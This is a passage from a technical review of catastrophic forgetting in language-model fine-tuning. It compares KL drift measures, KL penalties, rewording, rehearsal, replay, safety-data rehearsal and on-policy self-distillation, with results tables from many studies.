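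Response length probably accounts for much of the difference between tasks. Luo and colleagues show in the proof of their forgetting bound that the KL of a whole response equals the average KL per token times the number of tokens. An average KL of 0.1 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over a 10-token answer and 50 nats over a 500-token solution. Chen's group doesn't say whether it reports KL per token or per response, but its values above 1,000 look like per-response totals. Even GRPO's KL was 17 times as high on Countdown as on MMLU for Llama, which would make sense if the Countdown responses were much longer.

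Pooling the tasks also mixes different measures of forgetting, because each model is tested on tasks it wasn't trained on. These include IFEval for models trained on MMLU, and MMLU for models trained on IFEval. A single curve may not fit both groups, even if drift predicts forgetting well within each task.

### Tests on other models in 2026

Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, compared several kinds of SFT and RL on Llama and Qwen models with one to eight billion parameters and found that forgetting rose steadily with KL on the new task's prompts. Their method saves ten checkpoints from a training run, has each one answer every prompt, and trains a new copy of the starting model on a mixture of those answers and the original ones. With this method, Qwen 2.5 3B scored 79.2% on science questions, against 80.5% before training, 51.8% after SFT on its own fixed answers and 42.7% after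 ordinary SFT. Drift was also low, which supports the explanation, but the result again relies on large differences between methods.

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) got mixed results in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*. They trained models on documents, with no questions or rewards, and measured KL per token so that length would not distort the measurement. The table gives the correlation between KL and forgetting.

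| Model | Training documents | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Invented news | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biomedical texts | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Invented news | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Biomedical texts | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Each correlation is calculated from only six models, so it must exceed about 0.81 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. None of these results can therefore confirm or refute the claim. Fine-tuning on the biomedical texts also caused less forgetting in general, so there was less forgetting for KL to predict.

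One number cannot describe what a model has lost, because losses vary by task. In the same experiments, Qwen 2.5 7B fell by 25 points on mathematics and 15 on instruction following after fine-tuning on the invented news, but by less than two on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles. Wang and colleagues found that after self-distillation, the largest losses were on tasks moderately similar to the training task, while performance on very similar and very different tasks mostly improved.

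Evolution strategies are an unusual test because they use fresh responses but don't train on the text. The algorithm makes copies of the current model with random noise added to their weights, scores each copy's responses, and moves the model's weights towards those of the copies that scored well. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown. The model nearly reached its best Countdown score after about 200 steps. But its score on HellaSwag, which tests an older ability, kept falling and ended about 10% below its peak, so fresh responses did not prevent forgetting here.

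HellaSwag scores fell as KL rose under evolution strategies, but the two were unrelated under GRPO. Abdi and colleagues conclude that KL is a less reliable indicator of forgetting when comparing the two algorithms, but GRPO caused hardly any forgetting, so there was little for KL to predict. They attribute the forgetting under evolution strategies to the size and spread of the weight changes, which were about a thousand times larger than GRPO's.

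In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, the RL model had moved further from the original model than the SFT model had, but it retained more. This is not a direct counterexample to the link between distance and forgetting, because the experiment measured KL on the old tasks' prompts and RL began from the SFT model instead of the original. RL may have restored some lost ability while moving the outputs further away. About 68% of the attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that the original model used for the science task were still in use after RL, compared with 52% after SFT.

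*GFT* (2026) uses average KL on the training data as a proxy for forgetting. In its experiments on a small mathematics model, SFT had the highest KL and also lost the most on older tests, so the substitution caused no error there. A study that measured only KL would miss reversals like those in Chen's data.

### Why lowering KL may not save capability

A high learning rate and training on text very unlike the model's own both increase drift and forgetting. Either could produce a strong correlation across runs even if drift itself did not cause forgetting. The oracle labels are better evidence, but they changed the whole training target, so KL was not the only thing that changed.

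Adding a KL penalty to an otherwise identical run is a more direct test. OpenAI's early experiments and those by Luo and colleagues found that such a penalty did not reliably prevent forgetting. Padmanabhan and colleagues added one to fine-tuning on documents, with these scores on a set of hard mathematics problems:

| Model and documents | Before training | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with KL penalty |
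|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, invented news | 37.2 | 23.9 | 36.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, invented news | 49.9 | 24.5 | 27.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, biomedical texts | 20.9 | 17.0 | 13.4 |

The penalty almost eliminated the loss in the smallest model, but that model also learned less of the news, answering 37.4% of questions about it correctly, down from 44.6%. The penalty did little for the 7B model and made Llama worse.

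*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports more success with models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, trained with LoRA. A weak penalty of 0.001 substantially reduced forgetting, and the models learned slightly more than without it. The best results came from combining a penalty with replay, which mixes in text resembling the earlier training data.

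The choice of prompts may explain part of this variation. Penalizing distance from the starting model on the new task's prompts restrains the model where it needs to change. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) applies the penalty to earlier data instead, and finds that this prevents forgetting better than ordinary training on the same data. The penalty then preserves the model's predictions on earlier data while leaving it free to change on new material. But this approach requires suitable earlier data, which developers were meant to be able to do without by measuring drift on new prompts.

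### Measuring drift during training

To track drift, a developer can set aside a few hundred prompts from the new task and have the starting model answer them once, before training. At each checkpoint, the current model reads those saved responses without writing any of its own, and a program averages

log π0(y|x) − log π(y|x)

over them. The result estimates KL(π0‖π). Comparing the two models' full next-token probabilities at every position gives a less noisy estimate, at the cost of more computation. Dividing by the number of tokens helps to separate a large change in behaviour from a small change spread over long responses.

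Distance from the starting model is most useful for comparing runs that share a starting model and a task. If one run reaches the same accuracy as another with a tenth of the distance, it is probably the safer choice. A sudden rise in distance during training is a good reason to test old abilities. A modest difference in distance between runs on two SFT datasets is weak evidence that one causes more forgetting, and no threshold carries over from one task to another.

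The loss on held-out training examples is not a good substitute for distance as a predictor of forgetting. Khan and colleagues describe an SFT run on mathematics in which this loss kept improving for the first 1,000 steps. By then the model's score on science questions had dropped 14.6 points, two thirds of the total drop by the end of the run.

SFT minimises the KL divergence from the source of its training text to the model. Adding unfiltered responses from the starting model to the training data therefore directly penalises drift from that model, on whatever prompts the developer chooses.

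## Fixed sets of self-generated data: rewording and rehearsal

A model can generate text once, or once per task, and then train with ordinary SFT, which takes less compute than RL. In rewording, the model restates each outside answer in its own words and trains on that version. In rehearsal, it trains on outside answers for the new task and on its own answers to other prompts, which keep it close to its old behaviour.

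### Rewording an outside answer

Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, introduced rewording as a remedy for forgetting. It has three steps:

1. The model sees a question and the outside answer, with an instruction to write its own response using that answer as a guide.
2. A simple program checks the result. In mathematics, it compares the two final answers, and if they differ, the outside answer goes into the training file instead.
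3. The model trains on this file with ordinary SFT. Its prompt now contains only the question.

Most of the experiments used LoRA on Llama 2 7B, a chat model. The table shows some of the scores, in percent. GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic problems.

| Trained on | Tested on | Before | Outside answers | Reworded answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Tool use | 19.6 | 34.8 | 36.6 |
| Tool use | GSM8K | 29.4 | 21.5 | 29.1 |
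| GSM8K | GSM8K | 29.4 | 31.9 | 34.4 |
| GSM8K | AlpacaEval | 66.0 | 23.4 | 66.7 |
| GSM8K | Resisting jailbreaks | 88.9 | 54.8 | 65.6 |
| Code | Code | 13.4 | 18.9 | 18.3 |
| Code | Tool use | 19.6 | 3.6 | 8.0 |

The comparison is fair because the models learned the new task about equally well from either kind of answer; on code, the gap was one problem out of 164. The share of the loss that remained varied widely. Rewording eliminated the loss in arithmetic after training on tool use and the loss in open-ended chat after training on arithmetic. But it left about two thirds of the loss in jailbreak resistance and almost three quarters of the loss in tool use after training on code. General knowledge barely changed with either kind of answer.

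### One training item

In one GSM8K problem from the paper, three friends earn $60 washing cars. Lisa earns half of it, Tommy earns half as much as Lisa, and the model must work out how much more Lisa earned than Tommy. The outside answer puts each step in its own short sentence and ends with "The answer is 15." Llama 2's version opens with "Here is the response:", joins the first two steps with "and", and ends with "Therefore, the answer is 15."

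The two versions have the same arithmetic and differ only in wording. Suppose the model, given just the question and the text so far, assigns the following probabilities to some of the tokens. The figures are invented, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability.

| Position | Outside answer | Reworded answer |
|---|---|---|
| First word | "Lisa": 30%, loss 1.20 | "Here": 10%, loss 2.30 |
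| After Lisa's 30 | Full stop: 10%, loss 2.30 | Comma: 50%, loss 0.69 |
| Result of 30 − 15 | "15": 98%, loss 0.02 | "15": 98%, loss 0.02 |
| Start of last sentence | "The": 5%, loss 3.00 | "Therefore": 60%, loss 0.51 |

The loss over these four tokens is about 6.5 for the outside answer and 3.5 for the reworded one. Almost none of this loss comes from the subtraction, which the model can already do. When the target token has probability p, SFT pushes its score up with a strength of 1 − p and pushes every other token's score down with a strength equal to that token's probability. At the start of the last sentence, the outside answer pushes "The" up with a strength of 0.95 and "Therefore" down with a strength of 0.60, even though "Therefore" was a good continuation. The reworded answer instead pushes "Therefore" up with a strength of 0.40.

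The first row shows why rewording differs from writing from scratch. "Here is the response" is a reply to the request for a rewording, and the model would be less likely to open that way if it saw only the question.

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, measured this difference with Llama 3 8B. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 1. On programming problems, perplexity was 4.83 for human answers, 1.69 for reworded ones and 1.16 for correct answers the model wrote unaided. On competition mathematics, rewording lowered perplexity much less, from 2.45 to 2.11, while the model's own correct answers had a perplexity of 1.34.

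### Does the model have to be the author?

Wu and colleagues then trained the model on each kind of text. They also tried a method without self-written text, in which they kept the human answers but ignored every token to which the model gave a probability below 40%. This removed between a fifth and a quarter of the tokens. Each cell gives the relative change on the trained task, then the average relative change on other tasks.

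| Training text | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Human answers | −2% / −35% | −18% / −14% |
| Reworded answers | −10% / −5% | +5% / −1% |
| Self-written correct answers | +2% / +3% | +10% / 0% |
| Human answers, unlikely tokens ignored | +3% / 0% | +6% / 0% |

Ignoring unlikely tokens worked about as well as training on self-written answers, and preparing the data took minutes of computing time instead of 17 hours or more. The absence of very improbable tokens seems to protect the model here, regardless of who wrote the text. However, the first row is a weak baseline. Training on human answers made the model worse at the task they were meant to teach, probably because the settings suited that text badly. Ignoring unlikely tokens would also be a poor way to teach new facts, since those are often the tokens that state the fact.

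Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, keep every token of the outside answer but soften the training targets. The teacher is a slowly updated copy of the model that sees the full answer in its prompt. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities at each position in that answer, and neither model generates any text.

They measured how strongly ordinary SFT suppresses alternatives at positions in tool-use answers where the copy was unsure of the next token even with the answer in view. The starting model assigned 10% probability to the correct token and a combined 88% to its five most likely alternatives. SFT changed these figures to 94% and 5%. The softened targets changed them to 86% and 10%, so the alternatives still lost most of their probability.

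Softening the targets had a correspondingly small effect on forgetting, which makes it a weak substitute for changing the text. Zhu and colleagues trained four models with three to eight billion parameters on tool use. SFT lowered their average on five older tests by 2.0 to 5.0 points, and softened targets lowered it by 1.2 to 4.7. The models also scored 1 to 8 points higher on the new task with softened targets than with SFT, so they did not forget less because they had learned less. When the task was to learn recent news, one of three models forgot slightly more with softened targets than with SFT.

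### Mixing in the model's own conversations

Rehearsal leaves the new task's answers unchanged. In *Talking to Yourself*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompt the starting model with only the marker that opens a user's turn. The model writes a question a user might ask, then answers it. They generate as many of these pairs as there are task examples, mix the two sets without filtering, and run ordinary SFT. The marker alone did not work well with Llama 2 models, so they asked those models for questions about everyday life.

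The task data were 10,000 examples of question answering, question writing, sentiment analysis, summarisation and translation. Other runs mixed in an equal number of examples from public datasets, including UltraChat, a collection of conversations. These are the results of training all the weights:

| Model and test | Before | Task data only | With UltraChat | With own conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
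| Llama 3 8B, new tasks | 12.2 | 50.5 | 50.3 | 50.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 75.8 | 51.5 | 67.4 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, IFEval | 61.1 | 38.0 | 54.0 | 63.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, new tasks | 20.2 | 52.8 | 52.7 | 52.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | 82.0 | 74.6 | 73.0 | 82.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 74.1 | 53.9 | 59.9 | 68.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, new tasks | 10.0 | 50.4 | 51.3 | 52.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | 23.0 | 10.9 | 21.9 | 21.3 |
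| Llama 2 7B, IFEval | 44.6 | 0.7 | 26.8 | 25.1 |

The gain on the new tasks was almost the same in every column, which makes this one of the cleaner comparisons of self-written and outside text. Qwen kept all its arithmetic ability and most of its ability to follow instructions. Llama 3 still lost nearly 8 points on GSM8K. Llama 2 lost almost 20 on IFEval, and rehearsing on UltraChat protected it slightly better than rehearsing on its own conversations. Sun, Chen and colleagues describe performance after rehearsal as comparable to the original models', which overstates the Llama 2 results.

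Rehearsing with more self-written text generally preserved more of the model's arithmetic ability, but once this text exceeded the task data by more than a quarter, the score on the new tasks fell sharply.

### Is style the cause?

Sun, Chen and colleagues argue that much forgetting comes from style. Outside data differ from the model's own text in templates, punctuation and phrasing, and learning to imitate them takes large updates that disturb weights other abilities rely on. Mixing in text the model wrote itself should counteract those updates, because that text is already in the model's style.

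In the first of two relevant experiments, they removed every conversation about mathematics, logic or code, about 5% of the text that Llama 3 had written. Trained with LoRA this time, Llama 3 scored 73.7 on GSM8K without those conversations and 74.2 with them, compared with 65.6 after training on task data alone. The improvement over task data alone therefore does not come from practice at arithmetic.

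In the second experiment, other models wrote the conversations for Llama 3 8B.

| Author of the conversations | New tasks | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conversations | 46.3 | 65.6 | 46.2 |
| Llama 3 8B itself | 49.5 | 74.2 | 57.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 46.9 | 72.8 | 60.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.1 | 65.7 | 55.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44.6 | 62.4 | 58.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 49.5 | 50.3 | 54.3 |

Training on conversations generated by any of the models improved instruction following, but only conversations from Llama 3 8B itself and a larger model from the same family preserved its arithmetic performance. Qwen's conversations lowered the arithmetic score slightly, even though Qwen is better at arithmetic than Llama 3. Text from a closely related model was nearly as good as the model's own, as in several of the RL comparisons.

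Both results are consistent with the style explanation, but they don't show that style is the cause. A model's own conversations reflect everything about how it responds, including its knowledge and reasoning habits. *Talking to Yourself* also assumes in its mathematical argument that each update splits cleanly into a part for style and a part for meaning. The counteracting force can't be present from the start, because updates on a model's own current samples cancel on average. The conversations therefore have almost no effect until the new task has changed the model. After that they pull it back, much as a KL penalty on general prompts would, whether the change was in style or in something else.

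Rewording tests the effect of style more directly, because it changes an answer's wording but mostly keeps its content. In Yang and colleagues' arithmetic run, rewording recovered the whole loss in open-ended chat but only a third of the loss in jailbreak resistance. Style may therefore explain the loss in chat much better than the loss in jailbreak resistance.

### Replaying answers to earlier tasks

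*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* uses rehearsal while a model learns a series of eight tasks, such as summarising meetings and completing code. After each task, the model answers prompts from the tasks it has already learned, and a program scores the answers with each task's usual metric. The method adds the best answers to the training data for the next task. With a budget of 1%, it mixes about 50 answers with 5,000 new examples. The answers stay fixed during a task, but the model writes a new set before the next task.

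The table gives results for Qwen 2.5 7B. The last column is the average change in a task's score between the end of training on that task and the end of the series.

| Replayed answers | Budget | Final average score | Change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.0 | −13.9 |
| Original answers | 1% | 62.6 | −4.3 |
| Model's best answers | 1% | 65.5 | −2.3 |
| Original answers | 10% | 66.1 | −1.4 |
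| Model's best answers | 10% | 65.9 | −0.7 |
| Model's worst answers | 10% | 65.0 | −3.5 |

Replaying 1% of the original answers eliminated more than two thirds of the forgetting, and self-written answers then halved what was left. With 10% replay, original and self-written answers led to almost the same final score.

The last row weakens the paper's claim that replay works because the replayed data is close to the model's own distribution. The same model wrote its best and worst answers at the same time, yet replaying the worst ones caused more forgetting than replaying the originals. The paper attributes this to the model's tendency to assign low probability to bad answers, but this is an assumption for answers scored by task metrics. The experiment also measures how well a model keeps skills it has just learned, so it is weak evidence about the alignment tax, which concerns general abilities.

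### Protecting safety during later training

Training on harmless material such as arithmetic can undo a model's safety training, as it did for Llama 2 in the rewording experiments. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) try to prevent this with rehearsal. Most developers don't release the safety data they used, so the model writes safety-related requests and answers them itself. The researchers remove duplicates, irrelevant requests and text with an unusually high or low perplexity. A second model flags unsafe answers, and they replace these with revised versions. The resulting data makes up 10% of the training data for the new task.

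They trained four models on five tasks, including mathematics and medical questions. The table gives the average percentage of unsafe responses on four safety tests. Aegis and BeaverTails are publicly available safety datasets.

| Safety data mixed in | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 6.3 | 16.4 | 45.5 |
| Aegis | 2.5 | 3.6 | 11.8 | 12.8 |
| BeaverTails | 14.0 | 31.6 | 42.2 | 43.4 |
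| Developer's original data | 0.6 | not public | not public | not public |
| Self-generated, with revisions | 0.5 | 0.6 | 10.7 | 13.7 |

For OLMo 2, the self-generated data matched the originals. Accuracy on the new tasks was mostly within a point of the accuracy after training without safety data, but Mistral scored 9 points lower on a pronoun-resolution test and 4 points lower on medical questions.

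For Llama 3, most of the benefit came from the revisions. Using its unedited text reduced unsafe responses only from 6.3% to 5.9%. Dropping the unsafe answers lowered the rate to 5.0%, while revising them instead lowered it to 0.6%. On the hardest safety test, Llama 3 gave unsafe responses 10.5% of the time before this training and less than 1% partway through it. The method therefore added new safety training as well as preserving the old. The score does not measure needless refusals.

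### Errors and missing examples

A model can only accurately reword what it understands. In an example from Yang and colleagues, Llama 2 introduces an error when it rewords a correct explanation of how to select part of a list in Python. Its version has `a[-2]` returning the last two elements, when it returns only the second-to-last. An automatic check of the final answer would not catch this mistake, because an explanation has no final answer. Even in mathematics, Wu and colleagues checked only the final answers of reworded solutions, not the working. When they trained Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model, on its own rewordings of competition mathematics, its score on that subject fell by 29%, compared with 23% when they trained it on human answers.

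A developer without reference answers can keep the responses to which the model gave the highest probability. In the replay experiments, this worked almost as well overall as proper scoring. On one set of arithmetic problems, though, the final score was 59.6%, compared with 67.7% with proper scoring, because the filter kept wrong answers to which the model had given a high probability.

Filtering also changes which questions the model learns from. If the model writes five answers to each question and trains on all the correct ones, a question it always answers correctly contributes five examples, one it answers correctly a fifth of the time contributes one on average, and one it never answers correctly contributes none. The training data then concentrate on what the model already knows. Yang and colleagues keep every question by using the outside answer when the model's own answer is rejected,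 but this leaves unfamiliar wording in the answers to the hardest questions, from which the model has the most to learn.

Revised examples can become scarce in a similar way. Fewer than a tenth of the answers in *GR-SAP* were unsafe, so Fang and colleagues over-represented the revised ones. When they raised the share of safety data from 10% to 30%, unsafe responses became more common again. They attribute this to noise in the additional data, but the revised examples may also have run out and so made up a smaller share of the safety data.

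### Why fixed self-generated answers sometimes fail

Chen and colleagues found that models trained on their own correct answers, generated once before training, could forget roughly as much as models trained on a larger model's answers. This doesn't contradict the results for rehearsal, because all of the training answers were responses to prompts from the new task. Nothing in the data preserved the models' behavior on other prompts, which is what rehearsal data is added to do.

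The conflict with Wu and colleagues is harder to resolve. They generated and filtered self-written answers in almost the same way as Chen and colleagues, yet Llama 3 8B forgot nothing. One difference is that Wu and colleagues compared self-written answers with human ones, to which the model assigned very low probability, whereas Chen and colleagues compared them with a larger Llama model's answers, which are probably already close to what a small Llama model writes. This could explain why switching to self-written answers helped so little in Chen and colleagues' experiments, at least for the Llama models, but not why both kinds of answer caused so much forgetting.

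The training settings are a likelier cause of that. Wu and colleagues used LoRA throughout, which limits how much a model can change. Chen and colleagues trained their small models at ten times the learning rate that Sun, Chen and colleagues used when training all the weights. At a high enough rate, training a model even on its own answers can change it a great deal once filtering and repetition have skewed them. Running Wu and colleagues' procedure at several learning rates, with and without LoRA, would show how much of the disagreement these settings explain.

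The choice of tests may explain some of the rest. Chen and colleagues included two safety tests in their average, while Wu and colleagues' main results cover programming, mathematics, database queries and science questions. Yang and colleagues' model kept its chat ability after training on reworded arithmetic but lost 23 points of jailbreak resistance. Without safety tests, the same run would have appeared almost free of forgetting.

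## Self-distillation on fresh outputs: results and failures

On-policy self-distillation avoids stale answers by generating new ones at every step, as RL does. It needs no reward function, because the training signal comes from a copy of the model with extra information in its prompt. Two papers from January 2026 reported that models trained this way learned new tasks with little forgetting. By September, other groups had found cases where the method harmed older abilities, the ability it was meant to improve, or all of the model's abilities.

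### One training step

Each step has three parts:

1. The student, which is the model in training, answers a prompt x.
2. The teacher, a copy of the same model, receives x together with extra information c, such as a demonstration, a correct solution or an error message. It writes nothing. It reads the student's answer and, at each position, gives a probability to every possible next token.
3. The training program adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

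If sₜ is the part of the answer before position t, the loss is

Σₜ KL(π(·|x, sₜ) ‖ π̄(·|x, c, sₜ))

where π is the student, π̄ is the teacher, and the dot stands for all possible next tokens. The update changes only the student. If it also changed the teacher, the two could come to agree because the teacher had learned to ignore the extra information.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* gives an example in which Qwen3-8B is asked for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes `range(1, n + 1)` and receives the feedback "Don't include n." A copy of the model with that feedback in its prompt gives a lower probability than the original to the few tokens that bring n into the range, and about the same probability to nearly all the others.

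In an invented example, the student gives the plus sign a probability of 90% after `n` and a closing bracket 8%, while the teacher gives them 20% and 75%. Each token's weight is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's, which is −1.50 for the plus sign and +2.24 for the bracket. The update therefore makes the student less likely to add 1. The weight on `def` is about zero because the student and teacher agree there. GRPO would score the answer as a whole and give `def` the same negative weight as the plus sign.

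The teacher's weights can stay frozen or follow the student's. In the usual moving version, the program updates the teacher after each step:

teacher ← (1 − α) × teacher + α × student

At α = 0 the teacher is frozen, and at α = 1 it is always identical to the student apart from its prompt. In between, the original weights make up less of the teacher with each step. After 50 steps, they make up 61% of it if α is 1%, and 8% if α is 5%.

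### Learning from demonstrations

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) call their version self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). They show the teacher a demonstration of a good answer to the same question, then ask it for its own response. They treat the gap between the teacher's and the student's log-probabilities as an implicit reward, so a set of demonstrations can replace a reward function.

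This works only if the demonstration makes the model accurate without changing it too much. On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose the right call 42% of the time on its own and every time with a demonstration in its prompt. The prompted model, which serves as the teacher, was 0.68 nats from the starting model, compared with 1.26 for a model trained with SFT on the same demonstrations. The teacher may still not be the closest accurate model, which is where RL should end up according to the theory in *RL's Razor*.

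The researchers trained the model separately on chemistry questions, tool use and medical questions, and tested it on six older benchmarks, including MMLU, IFEval and a programming test. The model learned each new task better with SDFT than with SFT, and SDFT was the only method tested that achieved this without a significant fall in scores on the older benchmarks. They then trained one model on all three tasks in turn. With SFT, performance on each task dropped once training moved to the next, but with SDFT the model kept its earlier skills.

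Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that some forgetting remains. The size of the advantage over SFT is also uncertain, because Joshi and colleagues had trouble reproducing the amount of forgetting that Shenfeld and colleagues report for SFT.

Another experiment taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its pretraining ended. The indirect questions did not name any disaster. One example was which countries had needed humanitarian aid in 2025.

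| Method | All details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| No training, correct article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

These figures measure learning rather than forgetting, but are relevant because RL is poorly suited to teaching facts that a model never produces by chance. The teacher's prompt had to contain both the article and the answer; with the article alone, the first score was 75%.

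To test whether fresh answers matter, the researchers kept the same teacher on the tool-use task but had it write a fixed set of answers. The student trained on those answers, either with SFT or by matching the teacher's probabilities. Both versions beat ordinary SFT but fell short of SDFT. The researchers compared only accuracy on the new task, so the result doesn't show that fresh answers reduced forgetting.

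SDFT depends on how well the model learns from its prompt. On chemistry, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with SDFT than with SFT, while a 7-billion model did 4 points better and a 14-billion model 7 points better. SDFT also took about four times as long as SFT. The student picked up habits that made sense only for the teacher, such as opening with "Based on the text..." when its prompt contained no such text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss suppressed this habit, but the researchers call that a workaround.

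### Learning from feedback and successful attempts

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* introduces self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), which requires no demonstrations. The model attempts each problem several times. When the teacher scores a failed attempt, its prompt includes any error message and, if there is one, a successful attempt from the same batch.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on competitive programming and compared SDPO with GRPO and with SFT on successful answers that the teacher had written before training. The last column shows the average score on the four older tests, in percent.

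| Training | Programming | IFEval | Hard chat prompts | Creative writing | MMLU-Pro | Older tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 | 43.5 |
| SFT on teacher's answers | 42.7 | 83.7 | 11.2 | 8.9 | 61.9 | 41.4 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 82.2 | 12.0 | 10.8 | 62.3 | 41.8 |
| SDPO | 48.8 | 83.2 | 12.3 | 11.1 | 62.9 | 42.4 |

SDPO learned the most and lost the least, but all three methods lost only 1.1 to 2.1 points, and the paper gives no margins of error for these scores. SFT preserved instruction following better than either on-policy method, and most of its disadvantage comes from creative writing. SFT and GRPO can be compared fairly because they learned about equally well, and their average losses differ by only 0.4 points. The on-policy methods did avoid catastrophic forgetting in this experiment, as the paper concludes, but so did SFT on text from a copy of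 the same model.

How the teacher changed during training had a much larger effect. When the teacher's weights were always identical to the student's, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually diverged. A frozen teacher reached 48.8%, and a teacher whose weights moved 1% of the way toward the student's at each step reached 49.3%.

SDPO also shortened the model's answers. On science and tool-use tasks, they were on average less than a third as long as those of models trained with GRPO. On one chemistry question, the GRPO model wrote 5,549 tokens, including "Wait" 25 times, and got the answer wrong, while the SDPO model answered correctly in 764 tokens. The paper presents the shorter answers as a gain in efficiency, and accuracy did rise on these tasks, but later work on harder mathematics found a drawback.

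### Restoring instruction following

Thinking Machines wanted an assistant that knew the company's internal documents and still followed instructions. Training Qwen3-8B on the documents taught it the facts but nearly halved its IFEval score, so they used on-policy distillation to repair its instruction following.

| Model | Questions about the company | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
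| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then distilled from the original | 41% | 83% |

The chat data were Qwen3-8B's own answers to a public set of prompts, so the third row is a case of rehearsal. Answers from the larger Qwen3-32B preserved the model's chat ability less well, which agrees with the finding that rehearsal worked best for Llama 3 when it used the model's own conversations. But no proportion of chat data kept the full IFEval score. With LoRA, the model learned less about the company and still forgot.

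In the repair stage, the trained model answered general chat prompts and the original Qwen3-8B, acting as the teacher, scored each token. The teacher had no extra information because its ordinary behaviour was the target. This stage recovered most of the remaining loss, and the model's knowledge of the company also improved. The result fits the theory that forgetting depends on whether the training target includes the old behaviour.

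The repair may not work as well for other abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues applied the same procedure to models trained with SFT on new tasks, and it restored only part of the performance those models had lost across six benchmarks. Thinking Machines used only one benchmark, with chat prompts that suited it.

### Why SFT on a model's own samples causes drift

Thinking Machines also ran a test with no new task. The researchers had Qwen3-32B answer a set of chat prompts, then used SFT to train it on its own unfiltered answers. Although these answers contained nothing new for the model to learn, every practical learning rate lowered its IFEval score.

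Their explanation is that a finite batch never matches the model's distribution exactly. Suppose a model begins half its replies with "Sure". A batch of 16 replies could easily contain ten that begin that way instead of the expected eight. SFT on that batch raises the probability of "Sure", even though it didn't need to change. The answers not yet used for training then come from a slightly different model than the current one.

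On average, those answers move the model back toward its starting point, because the original model wrote them, but the correction is weak when the model is still close to that point. If the probability of "Sure" has risen to 52%, the average correction per batch is 2 percentage points, while the share of "Sure" in a batch of 16 typically varies by 12.5 points by chance. These random errors occur at every position and can accumulate across the network. When Thinking Machines gradually lowered the learning rate, the decline levelled off, but the model did not recover its original score before training ended.

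Distillation from a frozen copy doesn't have this problem. At the start, the student and the teacher give every token the same probability, so the update is exactly zero in every batch, while SFT's update is zero only on average. The same noise may cause some of the forgetting that Chen and colleagues saw with fixed self-written answers, in addition to filtering and repetition.

This protection disappears once the teacher's prompt includes a solution, because the two then disagree from the first step.

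### Four tasks in sequence

In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang and colleagues tested SDPO on a longer series of tasks than the earlier studies used. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, on mathematics, science, tool use and programming, in that order. The table shows percentage scores after the final task. AIME is a mathematics competition, and the last row averages ten tests, some on the trained subjects and some on others.

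| Test | Before | GRPO | SDPO, frozen teacher | SDPO, teacher moving at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 32.7 | 57.3 | 34.4 | 0.0 |
| Science | 50.5 | 61.9 | 70.7 | 0.0 |
| Tool use | 48.9 | 57.7 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Programming | 56.4 | 64.7 | 61.8 | 0.0 |
| GPQA | 62.9 | 64.6 | 51.8 | 0.0 |
| Logic puzzles | 81.6 | 89.5 | 72.2 | 0.0 |
| Average of ten | 61.6 | 69.9 | 52.6 | 0.0 |

GRPO improved every score in the table. SDPO with a frozen teacher learned mathematics much faster at first. It reached 56.4% on AIME after the first task, compared with 44.7% for GRPO, but lost nearly all of that gain by the end.

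After two tasks, GRPO and SDPO with a frozen teacher had almost identical averages across the ten tests, at 66.9% and 67.0%. Their results diverged during the third task, tool use. Training on tool use with SDPO lowered the tool-use score from 48.5% to 37.4%, and training on programming then lowered it to 9.9%. When Wang and colleagues trained the original model on tool use alone, SDPO raised the same score from 48.9% to 55.5%. After the first two tasks, the model could therefore no longer learn tool use through SDPO, so the poor final result reflects a failure to learn as well as forgetting.

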